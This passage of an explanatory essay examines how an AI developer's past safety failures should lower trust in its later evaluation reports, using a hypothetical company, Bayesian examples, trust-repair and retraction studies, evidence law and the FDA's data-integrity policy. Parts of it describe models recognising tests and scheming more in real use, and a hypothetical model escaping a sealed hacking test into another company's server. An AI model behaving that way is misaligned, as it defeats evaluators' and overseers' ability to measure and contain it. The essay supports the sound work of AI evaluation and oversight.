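# How a developer's past safety failures affect the credibility of its later evaluations and releases

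## What readers rely on when a developer reports a safety evaluation

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities and tendencies, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or to break into computer networks. These tests are called safety evaluations. The developer usually runs them, or hires someone to run them, and publishes the results in a system card, a document that describes the model's evaluations and safeguards at release. Most leading developers also have a safety framework, which is their published rules on which risks they test for and what they will do at each level of risk. Twelve of them published or updated one in 2025, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026).

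Governments, business customers and researchers read developers' safety reports but usually cannot repeat the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that as of December 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access that any paying user has. Readers must therefore decide how much to trust the company's own account, and its record is one of the few things they can use to judge. If a company once published a wrong score or lost control of a model, readers will be less willing to believe its next report. The amount of trust it loses depends on what went wrong and what the company did about it.

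A hypothetical company, Tessel, releases a model called Tessel-4. Its system card reports that the model correctly answered 48 percent of 200 questions about failed virology experiments. Trained virologists average 55 percent. Tessel's safety framework requires stronger safeguards at 55 percent or above, so the company concludes that the model is safe to release without them.

### From test to published claim

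To pick a test, Tessel's staff started from a threat model, an account of who might do harm and what help that person would need. In theirs, a biology graduate with little laboratory experience wants to grow a dangerous virus. Questions about failed experiments are a reasonable stand-in for the help he would need, provided they resemble the problems that would stop him. Readers of the card cannot check this, because they see neither the questions nor the tests that Tessel tried and dropped. They also don't know when Tessel settled on 55 percent, and a company that sets its threshold after seeing the result can set it just above that result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests under which developers print a sample question, name the scores that would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability,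 and state whether they fixed those scores before running the test.

The score also depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's full ability. This work, called elicitation, can include better prompts, access to tools, repeated attempts and extra training for the task. Suppose Tessel-4 scores 48 percent with one attempt and no tools, and 61 percent when it can search the literature and try each question five times. Both scores are accurate, but the second is a better guide to what a determined misuser could get out of the model. McCaslin and colleagues cite findings that tools, step-by-step prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in many stages) can each raise a score to the level of a much larger model. A low score on its own is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge, the testers may have given up early, or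 the model may have refused to answer.

Readers also need to know which version of Tessel-4 the staff tested. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at different points in training, and an early one may be weaker than the one customers get. Testing with the refusal training and content filters switched on measures what an ordinary user would encounter, while testing without them comes closer to what someone gets after bypassing them. Even the same checkpoint can behave differently in use, because a new tool or a looser filter changes what the system can do. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. Unless Tessel identifies the version and lists the safeguards active during the test, readers have to assume that the tested system matches the released one.

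A model's score depends partly on how its answers are marked. Tessel's 48 percent means 96 right answers out of 200. If the marking scheme rejected 30 further answers only because they used different units from the answer key, the fair score is 126 out of 200, or 63 percent, which is above the threshold. Scores from small tests are also less precise. If the questions are treated as a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval around 48 percent runs from about 41 to 55, which nearly reaches the threshold. With 50 questions, it would run from 34 to 62. Where another AI model does the marking, it may favour answers from its own model family.

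The answer format matters too, because it can hide differences between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's models o1 and o3 both scored 59 percent when they had to pick one right answer from a list. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later asked both models for every right answer, o1 scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44 percent. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder format only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI did not disregard published guidance. Still, readers who saw only the original scores would have missed o3's improvement over o1.

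A developer may or may not include all of this in its system card. Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, against the STREAM standard. They chose reports with some of the most detailed documentation then available. None gave a sample question for its chemical and biological benchmarks, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would overturn its conclusions. Reporting practices may have changed since then. There are also good reasons for some gaps, because publishing a detailed question about growing a pathogen would itself be hazardous. In those cases, the standard allows an independent body to see the material and vouch for it.

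A more detailed card would help, but only to a point. McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard covers the quality of reporting and that a developer can satisfy it with a badly flawed test. A checklist also wouldn't catch a false number, because someone reading that a model scored 48 percent can't tell from the card whether the test log says 48 or 63.

The last step is the release decision, where Tessel moves from "the model scored 48 percent" to "the model is safe enough". Vishwarupe and colleagues call the score a descriptive claim and the verdict a normative one, and they argue that AI developers reverse the usual scientific practice by publishing less evidence for more consequential claims. Readers don't know whether Tessel's biologists had three weeks to study the results or two days, or whether one of them objected. The people who judge the risk also work for a company that wants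 to release the model, and Brundage and colleagues warn of pressure on safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early.

### Four kinds of failure

Suppose something went wrong with Tessel's previous model, Tessel-3. Readers should doubt different parts of the new card depending on what went wrong.

The simplest possibility is that the developer misreported a result. Tessel published 41 percent for Tessel-3 when its own records had 58 percent. Readers then have reason to doubt any figure in the new card that they cannot check against a log.

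An invalid test is different, because every reported number can be correct even though the test didn't measure what Tessel claimed it did. Perhaps the questions had leaked into the training data, or the model recognised the test and behaved differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) measures this change in behaviour with the evaluation differential, which is the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate in ordinary use. In the paper's worked example, a model schemes in 5 percent of test runs, and the developer claims a rate of at most 10 percent in real use. If other evidence puts the differential at minus 20 percentage points, the real rate is 5 + 20 = 25 percent, so the claim is false even though the developer reported the test result honestly.

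More runs of the same kind do not show whether a model behaves differently in tests than in use. The paper's proof compares two imaginary models, one that shows a behaviour always in tests and never in use, and one that shows it half the time in both. Over an equal mix of the two settings, each model averages 50 percent, so the average is the same for both. The paper also cites some evidence that models can recognise tests. Anthropic's researchers looked at a model's internal activity and found signs that it recognised a test in about 26 percent of the problems in one coding benchmark, against under 1 percent of real conversations. Recognising a test need not change a model's behaviour, but in experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, covert misbehaviour rose when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation.

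A broken commitment casts doubt on a developer's later promises but not on its evaluation scores. Tessel had promised that outside biologists would examine every model before release, but it released Tessel-3 without them. That gives readers reason to doubt the promises in Tessel's new card, such as a pledge to watch for misuse and withdraw the model if it finds any, because they cannot test those promises when the card is published.

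The remaining kind of failure is harm or loss of control outside the laboratory. During a hacking test that Tessel's engineers thought they had sealed off from the internet, Tessel-3 got out and entered another company's server. This casts doubt on Tessel's safeguards and on any earlier tests that had led staff not to expect it. Unlike the other kinds, this one has an outside victim, who may notice the failure and report it before Tessel does.

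### Competence and integrity

Each of these failures is a competence failure if it comes from a lack of skill or care, and an integrity failure if it comes from dishonesty. The distinction comes from research on trust between people. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) defines competence-based trust as the belief that someone has the skills a job requires, and integrity-based trust as the belief that the person keeps to principles one finds acceptable.

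People weigh bad news about competence and honesty differently. They tend to discount one poor performance because anyone can perform badly once. But they assume that honest people don't cheat even when they would benefit from it, so a single dishonest act counts heavily. Later good conduct does little to offset that act, because dishonest people also behave well when someone is watching. After a deliberate falsification by Tessel, a clean-looking card for its next model is therefore weak evidence of reform.

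In two experiments in the same paper, an apology repaired trust better than a denial after a failure of competence, and a denial repaired it better after a failure of integrity. Readers of system cards should apply this result carefully because the experiments measured only how well each response restored trust. Someone deciding whether to believe Tessel needs to know whether trust is warranted, and a persuasive denial can be false.

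A company's mistakes often come from a procedure that will stay in place unless someone changes it. That is a reason to take a single competence failure by a company more seriously than one by an individual. But responsibility is harder to assign in a company because, as Gillespie and Dietz point out in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, an organisation's failures typically have several contributors. A false score could result from company policy or from the actions of one frightened employee.

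One event can also be both kinds of failure. Suppose a Tessel engineer carelessly reads the wrong file and enters 41 percent in the card instead of 58. Two weeks later a colleague notices and tells her manager, who decides to leave the card as it is because customers have already signed contracts. Tessel is now concealing the correct result.

Outsiders can seldom tell when a developer began concealing a mistake, because the evidence is in messages and meeting notes. Auditors have trouble too. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit for AI developers. The lower two can catch errors but are less likely to catch intentional deception. The upper two are meant to deal with deception, but in January 2026 the researchers judged that neither was feasible yet.

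### What each remedy can answer

Disclosure is the developer's own account of the failure, given to the public, a regulator or the people affected. Tessel, for example, might publish the correct score, the date staff found the error and the names of those who knew. The weakness of disclosure is that it comes from the people whose word is in doubt. It deserves more belief when someone else has facts to check it against, as the owner of the breached server does.

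Remediation means changing whatever caused the failure so that it does not happen again, so the remedy has to fit the cause. If an engineer misread a file, Tessel can have a second person compare every figure in the card with the log. That check would not stop a manager from suppressing a known correction, but letting safety staff publish corrections without the manager's consent could. Readers usually hear about such changes from the developer, and staff may not follow a new rule. An auditor with access can check whether they do. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors read decision records and release checklists, and ask staff whether they follow the checklists.

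Even a full confession and a sensible repair don't establish whether Tessel-4 really scored 48 percent. Of all the remedies, only independent re-testing, in which someone other than the developer repeats the test or runs a new one, bears directly on that figure. Repeating the test is enough to expose a false number but not an invalid test, because a model that recognised the questions the first time may well recognise them again. To expose an invalid test, the assessor needs new questions or conditions closer to ordinary use. The assessor also has to know that the tested model is the one customers get. Brundage and colleagues suggest re-running a sample of the developer's internal evaluations and using statistical signatures to match the audited model to the deployed one. How much readers can learn from re-testing also depends heavily on the terms of access, including what the assessor may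 publish.

A re-test still covers the model only at the time of testing. Outside monitoring, meaning continued observation by people who do not answer to the developer, also covers later changes to the model, new incidents, and whether Tessel keeps its promises. It is the natural remedy for a broken commitment, which a test score cannot repair. Some evidence suggests that it also wins back trust. Gillespie and Dietz cite a study in which consumers thought better of an organisation that had voluntarily accepted monitoring and sanctions, although the study again measured only perception.

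Researchers on trust repair doubt that any one of these steps is enough after a serious failure. *Repairing Trust in Organizations and Institutions* (Bachmann, Gillespie and Priem, 2015) reviews six mechanisms for restoring trust and concludes that none is enough alone. Probability partly determines how much a given failure should lower belief in the next result and how much a re-test should raise it again.

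Sometimes Tessel will have good reason to withhold the evidence from everyone, because the test questions are too dangerous to share even in confidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues would then have the developer make a narrower claim. Tessel could still report that one version of the model, with stated tools and safeguards, scored 48 percent on a private test, but it could not cite that score as evidence that the model is safe to release.

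## How much an earlier failure should lower confidence in a later result

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The revised probability depends on how likely the hypothesis seemed beforehand and how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, compared with if it were false. Readers of Tessel's system card can apply the rule twice. They can first use Tessel-3's failure to revise their estimate of how reliable the company's testing and reporting are, then use that estimate to decide how much weight to give a good result for Tessel-4.

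### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 5 percent of developers have an unreliable reporting process, one that often passes unsafe models because the staff are dishonest or careless. Of these unreliable developers, 60 percent have a serious failure, compared with 5 percent of reliable ones. Reliable developers disclose 80 percent of their failures, unreliable ones disclose 30 percent, and outsiders find the rest.

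Out of 10,000 developers, 500 are unreliable. Of those, 300 have a serious failure; 90 disclose it and outsiders find the other 210. Of the 9,500 reliable developers, 475 have a serious failure; 380 disclose it and outsiders find the other 95. So if Tessel disclosed the failure itself, it belongs to a group of 470 developers, of which 90, or 19 percent, are unreliable. If outsiders found the failure, Tessel belongs to a group of 305, of which 210, or 69 percent, are unreliable.

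Even after Tessel discloses the failure, the chance that it is unreliable stays above the original 5 percent, because reliable developers seldom have a serious failure to disclose. Disclosure lowers that chance only if unreliable developers disclose their failures less often than reliable ones do. If a journalist already has the story, and unreliable developers in that position disclose 70 percent of the time, the chance that Tessel is unreliable after disclosing is 36 percent. A disclosure made before anyone was asking questions therefore deserves more credit than one made the day before the story is published.

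The kind of failure also matters. A 5 percent failure rate for reliable developers is plausible for a badly isolated test, a mistake that a careful company might occasionally make, but it is too high for deliberate falsification. If reliable developers falsified results only 0.5 percent of the time, and the rate for unreliable developers stayed at 60 percent, the failure alone would raise the chance of unreliability to 86 percent, compared with 39 percent under the original figures.

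Now Tessel reports that Tessel-4 has passed its safety evaluation. Before the test, readers thought there was a 20 percent chance that the model was unsafe. Safe models pass 95 percent of the time. Unsafe models pass 10 percent of the time if the developer's reporting is reliable and 80 percent if it is unreliable. If outsiders found the earlier failure, an unsafe Tessel-4 would pass with this probability:

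0.689 × 0.80 + 0.311 × 0.10 = 0.582

The chance that the model is unsafe and passes is 0.20 × 0.582 = 0.1164. The chance that it is safe and passes is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The chance that it is unsafe, given that it passed, is therefore 0.1164 / (0.1164 + 0.76), or 13.3 percent. The other figures below are calculated the same way.

| What readers know about Tessel-3 | Chance that Tessel's reporting is unreliable | Chance that Tessel-4 is unsafe if Tessel reports a pass | Chance that Tessel-4 is unsafe if Tessel reports a fail |
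|---|---|---|---|
| No known failure | 5% | 3.4% | 81% |
| A failure that Tessel disclosed | 19% | 5.8% | 79% |
| A failure that outsiders found | 69% | 13.3% | 68% |

In the first row, Tessel is a newcomer. If Tessel-3 had been released and retired without a serious failure, and readers could count on outsiders to find anything the company hid, the 5 percent would fall to about 2 percent.

The last column shows why readers should still take a failed evaluation seriously even when they distrust the developer. A pass from the tainted Tessel lowers the chance of danger only from 20 percent to 13.3 percent, while a pass from a newcomer would lower it to 3.4 percent. A fail from Tessel still raises it to 68 percent, not far below the 81 percent for a newcomer. This is because the unreliable process in this example passes more unsafe models without failing more safe ones.

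That assumption can be wrong, because a sloppy laboratory may also produce false alarms, and a company might exaggerate a model's dangerous abilities to make its product look powerful. If unreliable developers' tests failed 30 percent of their safe models, a failing result from the tainted Tessel would raise the chance of danger to only 32 percent.

An independent re-test restores most of the lost confidence. Suppose an outside laboratory, whose test passes 15 percent of unsafe models and 95 percent of safe ones, also passes Tessel-4. The chance that the model is unsafe falls from 13.3 percent to 2.4 percent, which is lower than for a newcomer's model that nobody has re-tested. But if Tessel set the conditions, for example by giving the laboratory three days and an early checkpoint, the test might pass 60 percent of unsafe models. A pass would then lower the chance only to 8.8 percent. If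 Tessel-4 failed the independent test, the chance that it is unsafe would rise to 72 percent. The chance that Tessel's reporting is unreliable would also rise, to 87 percent, because the company had just passed the same model.

These figures assume that the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. If Tessel-4 recognises both as tests, the second pass adds much less evidence. The 5 percent starting figure is also a guess, because nobody has measured the true rate for AI developers. Starting from 20 percent would give a 53 percent chance of unreliability after self-disclosure and 91 percent after discovery by outsiders. The example is therefore better for comparing pieces of evidence than for producing a number to act on.

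### What retractions do to a scientist's other papers

After a journal retracts a paper, citations to the author's other papers give a rough record of how much other researchers still believe those papers. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied 667 retracted papers whose 1,737 authors had each had only one retraction. They compared each of 45,039 earlier, unretracted papers by those authors with papers from the same field and year that had a similar citation history up to the retraction.

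When someone other than the authors had reported the error that led to a retraction, citations to the authors' earlier papers fell by 4.7 percent in the first two years and by 12.5 percent after five years or more, with an average loss of 6.9 percent. When the authors had reported the error, their earlier papers showed no statistically significant loss. The retracted papers lost 86 percent of their annual citations in the long run after a self-report and 82 percent otherwise. So scientists largely stopped citing the faulty result in both cases, but they discounted the authors' earlier work only when someone else had reported the error.

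That fits the pattern in the worked example, but it doesn't prove that self-reporting restored trust in the researchers. Lu and colleagues point out that self-reported errors may have been more innocent or easier to explain. Researchers chose whether to report their own errors, and those with a contaminated sample had less to lose than those who had invented data. Only about 22 percent of the retractions in the wider database were self-reported.

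*The Career Effects of Scandal* (2017), a study of biomedical researchers in the United States by Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, looked more directly at the reason for the retraction. Citations to the researchers' earlier, unretracted articles fell by about 10 percent relative to those of comparable scientists. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* summarizes an earlier analysis of this kind, in which the drop was about 20 percent where the retraction involved misconduct. Readers evidently saw misconduct as a stronger reason than an honest mistake to doubt the same person's other papers.

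Azoulay and his co-authors found that eminent researchers lost more than lesser-known ones after misconduct. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2013) found that eminent co-authors lost few citations. These findings appear to conflict, perhaps because the two groups made different comparisons. Jin's group studied how blame falls within a team, where readers may assume that the junior member was at fault. Azoulay's group compared scientists who had a retraction with others who had none.

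These penalties are all much smaller than the changes in the worked example, probably partly because scientists have other grounds for believing an old paper, such as later experiments that built on it. A new system card has no such history. Citations are also an imperfect measure of belief. Lu and colleagues cite research suggesting that at least half of the later citations to retracted papers still accept the original claims.

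### Apologies, denials and lies

Unlike citation records, experiments can separate the effect of a failure from the effect of what the culprit says about it. Kim and colleagues found that apology works better after a competence failure and denial works better after an integrity failure. In their first experiment, 200 business students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter raised an accusation that the candidate, in her last job, had filed a tax return that understated a client's income, either because she didn't know the tax code or on purpose. The candidate then either apologised and promised that it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

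Students who heard her accused of ignorance rated her integrity at 5.32 on a seven-point scale if she apologised and 4.27 if she denied it. Those who heard that she had done it on purpose rated her at 2.73 after an apology and 4.39 after a denial. In that case, her ratings were higher after the denial, even though she offered no evidence, because it left room for doubt that the apology removed.

A second experiment, with 444 students, added a ruling from the state accountancy board that the job candidate was guilty or innocent. Candidates found guilty of deliberate misfiling got almost the same integrity rating whether they had apologised (2.63) or denied it (2.72), although students were less willing to hire those who had lied. When the board found a candidate guilty of an honest mistake, she kept an integrity rating of 4.60 if she had admitted not knowing the tax code, but fell to 2.62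 if she had denied it, about as low as the candidates who had cheated on purpose. A developer that makes an honest mistake therefore has a good deal to lose by covering it up, if someone eventually finds out.

In a pilot study with 71 other students, even a hearsay accusation of deliberate misfiling cut the candidate's average integrity rating from 5.11 to 2.14. Readers of news about an AI developer can likewise overreact to an accusation that no court or investigator has tested. In the worked example, Tessel-3 certainly failed. If a failure is only alleged, the chance of unreliability should rise by a smaller amount, in proportion to the allegation's credibility.

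*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, which found that declining to comment was a poor response to both kinds of failure. Like an apology, silence does not clear the accused of guilt, and it gives no sign that their behaviour will change.

Unlike these studies, *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) followed trust over time. Its 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played a game with real money. In each of seven rounds, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The partner was scripted to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every round after that. Half the participants also got written promises before the first two rounds that the partner would return $12,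 so they had the same losses but were also lied to. Before the third round, some participants received an apology, a promise to return $9 from then on, or both.

After a few fair returns, most participants who had lost money but had not been lied to were passing their $6 again. A promise raised the share who passed in the third round by 58 percentage points compared with no message, but the difference disappeared as the fair returns accumulated. Participants who had also been lied to recovered more slowly and less completely. Schweitzer and colleagues estimated that deception lowered their long-term probability of passing by 37 percentage points. It also removed nearly all of the promise's early benefit. The apology made no significant difference to how many people passed, with or without the lie.

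The apologies in the two studies differed, which may explain why that last result seems to contradict Kim's experiments. Kim's candidate said that the mistake would not happen again, whereas the apology from Schweitzer's partner only expressed regret, and any promise came separately. The promise may have been what restored trust. If so, an AI developer that has made an honest mistake gains more from making a specific commitment than from expressing regret, while one that has lied gains little from either and has to rely on its later conduct.

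The claim that trust never fully recovers from a lie is somewhat uncertain, because the long-term figure is extrapolated from seven rounds. The design also made trust easier to recover than it often is, because participants saw what the partner would have returned even in rounds when they kept their money. Someone who had stopped trusting him still learned that he had become fair, whereas a customer who leaves an AI developer after a scandal may never see its later good behaviour.

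### From individuals to firms

Most of these participants were students judging one person, and trust in a company is different. Research on organisations partly supports the experiments' findings. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi cite several studies in which integrity failures reduced trust in organisations more than competence failures did, and in which apologies helped less after integrity failures. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared six responses to both kinds of failure and concluded that apology and denial were the most effective. Practical advice has distinguished less between the two kinds. Fuoli et al. note that crisis-communication specialists have generally recommended that companies apologise.

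Much of the organisational research measures what customers feel and whether they stay. A customer can stay loyal to Tessel because its model is cheap and good at programming, and still disbelieve its virology results. The basic asymmetry between dishonesty and incompetence probably carries over best, because it rests on a sound inference from how rarely honest people cheat. The exact effect of a chief executive's apology, perhaps drafted by lawyers, is much harder to predict from a filmed job interview.

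Companies can also change in ways that individuals can't. Tessel can set up an oversight committee or dismiss the manager who suppressed a score. Kim and colleagues list such steps among the responses their experiments did not test. The retraction studies don't test them either, because they measure belief in papers written before the scandal, and so before any such changes.

Suppose, in the worked example, that Tessel overhauled its reporting after outsiders exposed its failure, and that readers give the overhaul a 50 percent chance of having made an unreliable process reliable. The chance that reporting is unreliable drops from 69 to 34 percent. If Tessel-4 then passes, the chance that it is unsafe is 8.2 percent, down from 13.3 percent without the overhaul. This is a smaller improvement than the independent re-test gave, and it depends on readers having some basis for the 50 percent estimate.

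### Building trust in order to spend it

The deceived players in the trust game had reason to stay wary after several fair returns, since a partner planning another betrayal might have made the same returns. The economist Joel Sobel modeled this problem in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). A sender knows a fact that a receiver needs for a decision. The receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The receiver acts on the sender's report and learns afterwards whether it was true. The two then meet again over a new decision, which may matter much more or much less than the last.

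In Sobel's model, a friend tells the truth, and an enemy gains from lying only while the receiver believes him. A single lie exposes the enemy for good, so he tells the truth while little is at stake and lies when a decision is important enough to be worth losing his credibility. To use invented figures, suppose a dishonest developer would gain $1 million from a false report about a small model and $100 million from one about its next flagship. Lying about the small model would ruin the larger opportunity, so the developer reports that model's results honestly.

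Good conduct in such a case proves very little, because an accurate report is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a dishonest developer would have been likely to falsify it. Suppose readers initially see a 5 percent chance that the developer is dishonest. If every dishonest developer would have told the truth about the small model, an accurate report should leave that estimate at 5 percent. If half of them would have lied, the report should lower it to 2.6 percent. Tessel would do more for its credibility by delaying a profitable launch because of a bad test result than by publishing ten accurate cards for models that nobody considered dangerous.

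Sobel's assumptions make the receiver's task easier than it is for readers of system cards. His sender always knows the truth, so any false report is a lie, whereas an AI developer can publish a wrong score by accident. His receiver also learns after every decision whether the report was accurate. If Tessel wrongly reports that a model can't help anyone grow a virus, the error may stay hidden for years or forever. A long run of apparently honest reports is then even weaker evidence than in Sobel's model.

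### False in one thing

Under an old legal maxim, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"), a jury could or even should reject all the testimony of a witness who had lied. American courts that still use it generally tell jurors that if a witness deliberately lied about something important, they may disregard the rest of the testimony or believe parts of it. John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a standard treatise on evidence, thought the maxim worthless, partly because jurors were already free to reject such testimony.

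The maxim is too strict if taken literally. Someone who rejected everything Tessel says would put the chance that Tessel-4 is unsafe at 20 percent whether Tessel reported a pass or a fail. That would ignore a reported fail, which is the most believable thing a distrusted developer can report. It is more sensible to apply the maxim only to lies that are deliberate and important, because those are the strongest evidence about the developer's other statements.

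The US Federal Rules of Evidence are even more cautious about drawing conclusions from past acts. Suppose a Tessel manager is on trial for falsifying the Tessel-4 score, and the prosecutor can show that he falsified the Tessel-3 score. Rule 404 bars the prosecutor from arguing that the earlier act shows he is the kind of person who falsifies scores and so probably did it again. The rule does allow earlier acts as evidence for other purposes, such as showing knowledge or the absence of a mistake. If the manager says he copied the wrong number by accident, the prosecutor may be able to use the Tessel-3 falsification as evidence that it was not an accident.

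If the manager testifies, his truthfulness becomes a separate issue, and Rule 608 applies. Other witnesses may say that he has a reputation for lying or that they consider him untruthful. The judge may let the prosecutor cross-examine him about particular lies, but if he denies them, the prosecutor generally can't bring in documents or more witnesses just to prove that he is a liar. Evidence that he is truthful is admissible only after someone has attacked his character for truthfulness.

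These limits exist largely because jurors may give character evidence too much weight or punish the defendant for the earlier act, and because arguments about old events could distract from the case being tried. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system card can ask for a re-test, and no one will go to prison if she is too suspicious. She therefore has no reason to ignore Tessel's record, though Rule 404 would often require a jury to do so. Still, the students' response to hearsay in Kim's pilot study suggests that the concern about people overreacting to bad character is well founded. Rule 608 also makes a useful distinction by admitting only conduct that bears on truthfulness, which would include falsifying a score but not, on its own, sealing a test badly.

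### Whether judging the source is a fallacy

Tessel's defenders could object that this reasoning makes an elementary error. Logic textbooks warn against the ad hominem argument, which attacks a speaker instead of what the speaker said, and the genetic fallacy, which judges a claim by its origin. They could argue that what happened with Tessel-3 doesn't change whether Tessel-4 can help someone grow a dangerous virus.

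The objection is right about arguments that readers can check for themselves. If Tessel argues that answering questions about failed experiments is a poor guide to real laboratory skill, readers can judge its reasons without considering the company's record. The same would be true of a score if Tessel published the questions, the answers and the model, so that anyone could repeat the test. But readers of a system card mostly have to trust the developer's report that certain tests took place and gave certain results. Their only reason to believe that report is the developer's reliability, so a past falsification directly weakens the case for believing it.

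The objection does identify a mistake that suspicious readers can make. Distrust of Tessel weakens the evidence that Tessel-4 is safe, but it is not evidence that the model is dangerous. In the worked example, a pass would lower the chance of danger from 20 percent to 17 even if readers were certain that Tessel's reporting was unreliable. A reader who raised the estimate above 20 percent because Tessel was the one reporting the pass would be committing the fallacy.

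## Falsified tests in regulated industries: Ranbaxy's drug data and Volkswagen's emissions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medicine based mainly on test results the company supplies. Its reviewers are in a similar position to readers of a system card, except that they can inspect the factory and keep the product off the market. In 1991 the agency set out rules, now known as the Application Integrity Policy, for what it would do when it could no longer trust an applicant's data.

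The rules grew out of a bribery scandal in the generic drug industry. Investigations that began in 1988 found that four FDA employees had taken illegal payments from generic companies and that eleven companies had falsified data. According to the FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), every company caught paying agency employees had also submitted fraudulent data. When the agency found fraud or discrepancies in one of a firm's applications, it usually found them in others too. These firms were already under investigation, so they are not a fair sample of the industry. But the finding explains why the agency refused to check only the applications in which it had already found problems.

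### The steps of the Application Integrity Policy

The FDA invokes its Application Integrity Policy when it finds a pattern of wrongful acts that raises a significant question about the reliability of an applicant's data. It doesn't need a criminal conviction or proof of intent to deceive. Some commenters asked it to exempt honest mistakes, but it declined because carelessness can also make data unreliable. The FDA's staff manual, also titled *Application Integrity Policy*, defines "wrongful acts" to include submitting data made unreliable by incompetence or poor procedures, and it treats two errors on an important matter as enough for a pattern.

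The difference between a competence failure and an integrity failure therefore has little effect on whether the policy applies, but more on what the company must do next. An applicant can sometimes correct an innocent error by amending its application, but it ordinarily loses the whole application if the data were fraudulent.

Once the FDA invokes the policy, its scientists stop reviewing the affected applications until the agency is satisfied that the data are reliable. Critics of the draft policy objected that this amounted to a ban without a hearing. The FDA replied that it was only postponing a decision and could still approve a delayed application. It also kept the power to continue reviewing important drugs while it checks their data, for example when a company is the only supplier.

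The company must then investigate itself with the help of an outside consultant who had no part in the wrongdoing. The FDA expects to receive the consultant's reports at the same time as the company does, so the company cannot edit them first. One commenter pointed to an earlier case in which a consultant had missed false statements. The FDA answered that it would not accept any consultant's findings without investigating further itself.

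The company also writes a corrective action plan, signed by its chief executive or another top official. The company has to identify everyone who may have been involved and remove them from authority over FDA-regulated matters, but it does not have to dismiss them. The plan covers training, ethics and procedures to prevent a repeat. The FDA acknowledged that no plan could guarantee honest conduct in the future.

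Meanwhile, the FDA carries out a validity assessment. Its staff inspect the company, study the outside audit and work out how far the problem spread. They may check only a few applications if one employee was solely responsible and could have affected only those, or everything the company has filed if the wrongdoing looks broader. Inspectors return after the company has carried out its plan and look for positive evidence that its data are reliable, such as working controls and documents that support one another.

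If the assessment reveals fraudulent data, the company usually cannot save the application by sending in correct figures. It has to file a new application that identifies the false parts of the original, and a top company official has to certify that the new application is accurate. The FDA may also ask for new tests of drugs already on sale.

The FDA instructs its staff not to lift the policy for only some of the affected applications, so a company can't clear its most profitable drug and neglect the rest. In the letter announcing the release, the agency also warns the company that monitoring will continue.

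Drug companies always have to show that their products are safe and effective, but FDA reviewers can ordinarily take the laboratory records behind an application as largely genuine and concentrate on what they prove. Under the policy, once the agency has a reasonable basis for doubting the records, the company has to establish that they are reliable before reviewers return to what they prove. Any doubt that remains counts against the applicant. If Tessel had falsified its score for Tessel-3, a similar rule would stop a regulator from considering the 48 percent for Tessel-4 until outsiders had checked the company's logs.

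The policy does little to reward disclosure. One commenter warned that a firm would have no incentive to report fraud in its own files if it thought the FDA was unlikely to discover it. The FDA agreed that incentives mattered but said it should consider them when deciding penalties. It would not make a general exception for firms that cooperated, although cooperation could help them re-establish their credibility. This position makes some sense, because a voluntary confession does not make the falsified data usable, even though it makes the company's other data more likely to be genuine, as in the worked example.

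Firms have spent very different lengths of time under the policy. The FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* shows that Diagnostic Products Corporation was removed after 18 months and Hill Dermaceuticals after ten years. The agency believes that five of the eleven firms still listed have gone out of business.

### Ranbaxy's refrigerated samples

Ranbaxy, a large Indian maker of generic drugs, had a factory at Paonta Sahib in northern India. To show how long a drug lasts, a company stores samples at room temperature, or in extra heat and humidity to speed up ageing, and tests them at fixed intervals, such as every three months. In February 2006, FDA inspectors found hundreds of the factory's samples in refrigerators. Cold usually slows a drug's breakdown, so a refrigerated tablet might pass a test it would have failed after months in a bathroom cabinet.

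Ranbaxy had not mentioned the refrigerators in its applications. According to a later letter from the FDA (2009) to the company's chief executive, Ranbaxy sent in corrected records in August 2006, two months after the agency issued a warning. The records showed that the company had carried out some tests months later than it had claimed. In other cases it had done the three-, six-, nine- and twelve-month tests on the same day or within a few days of each other. After sending these corrections, Ranbaxy continued to give the false dates for two of the drugs in its annual reports.

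In a wider audit, which the FDA received in July 2007, Ranbaxy and a hired consultant found 1,676 errors in the stability data for 15 approved drugs. In a group of pending applications, they found 2,257 errors in test dates and 1,385 in test results. Some of the corrections were also unreliable. For certain batches of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, one set of corrected reports showed that samples were refrigerated for up to 116 days. Ranbaxy's second set, filed about three months later, omitted the refrigeration and in places gave different dates and results. Three employees had prepared, checked and approved each set, so requiring a second person to check every figure would not have helped much.

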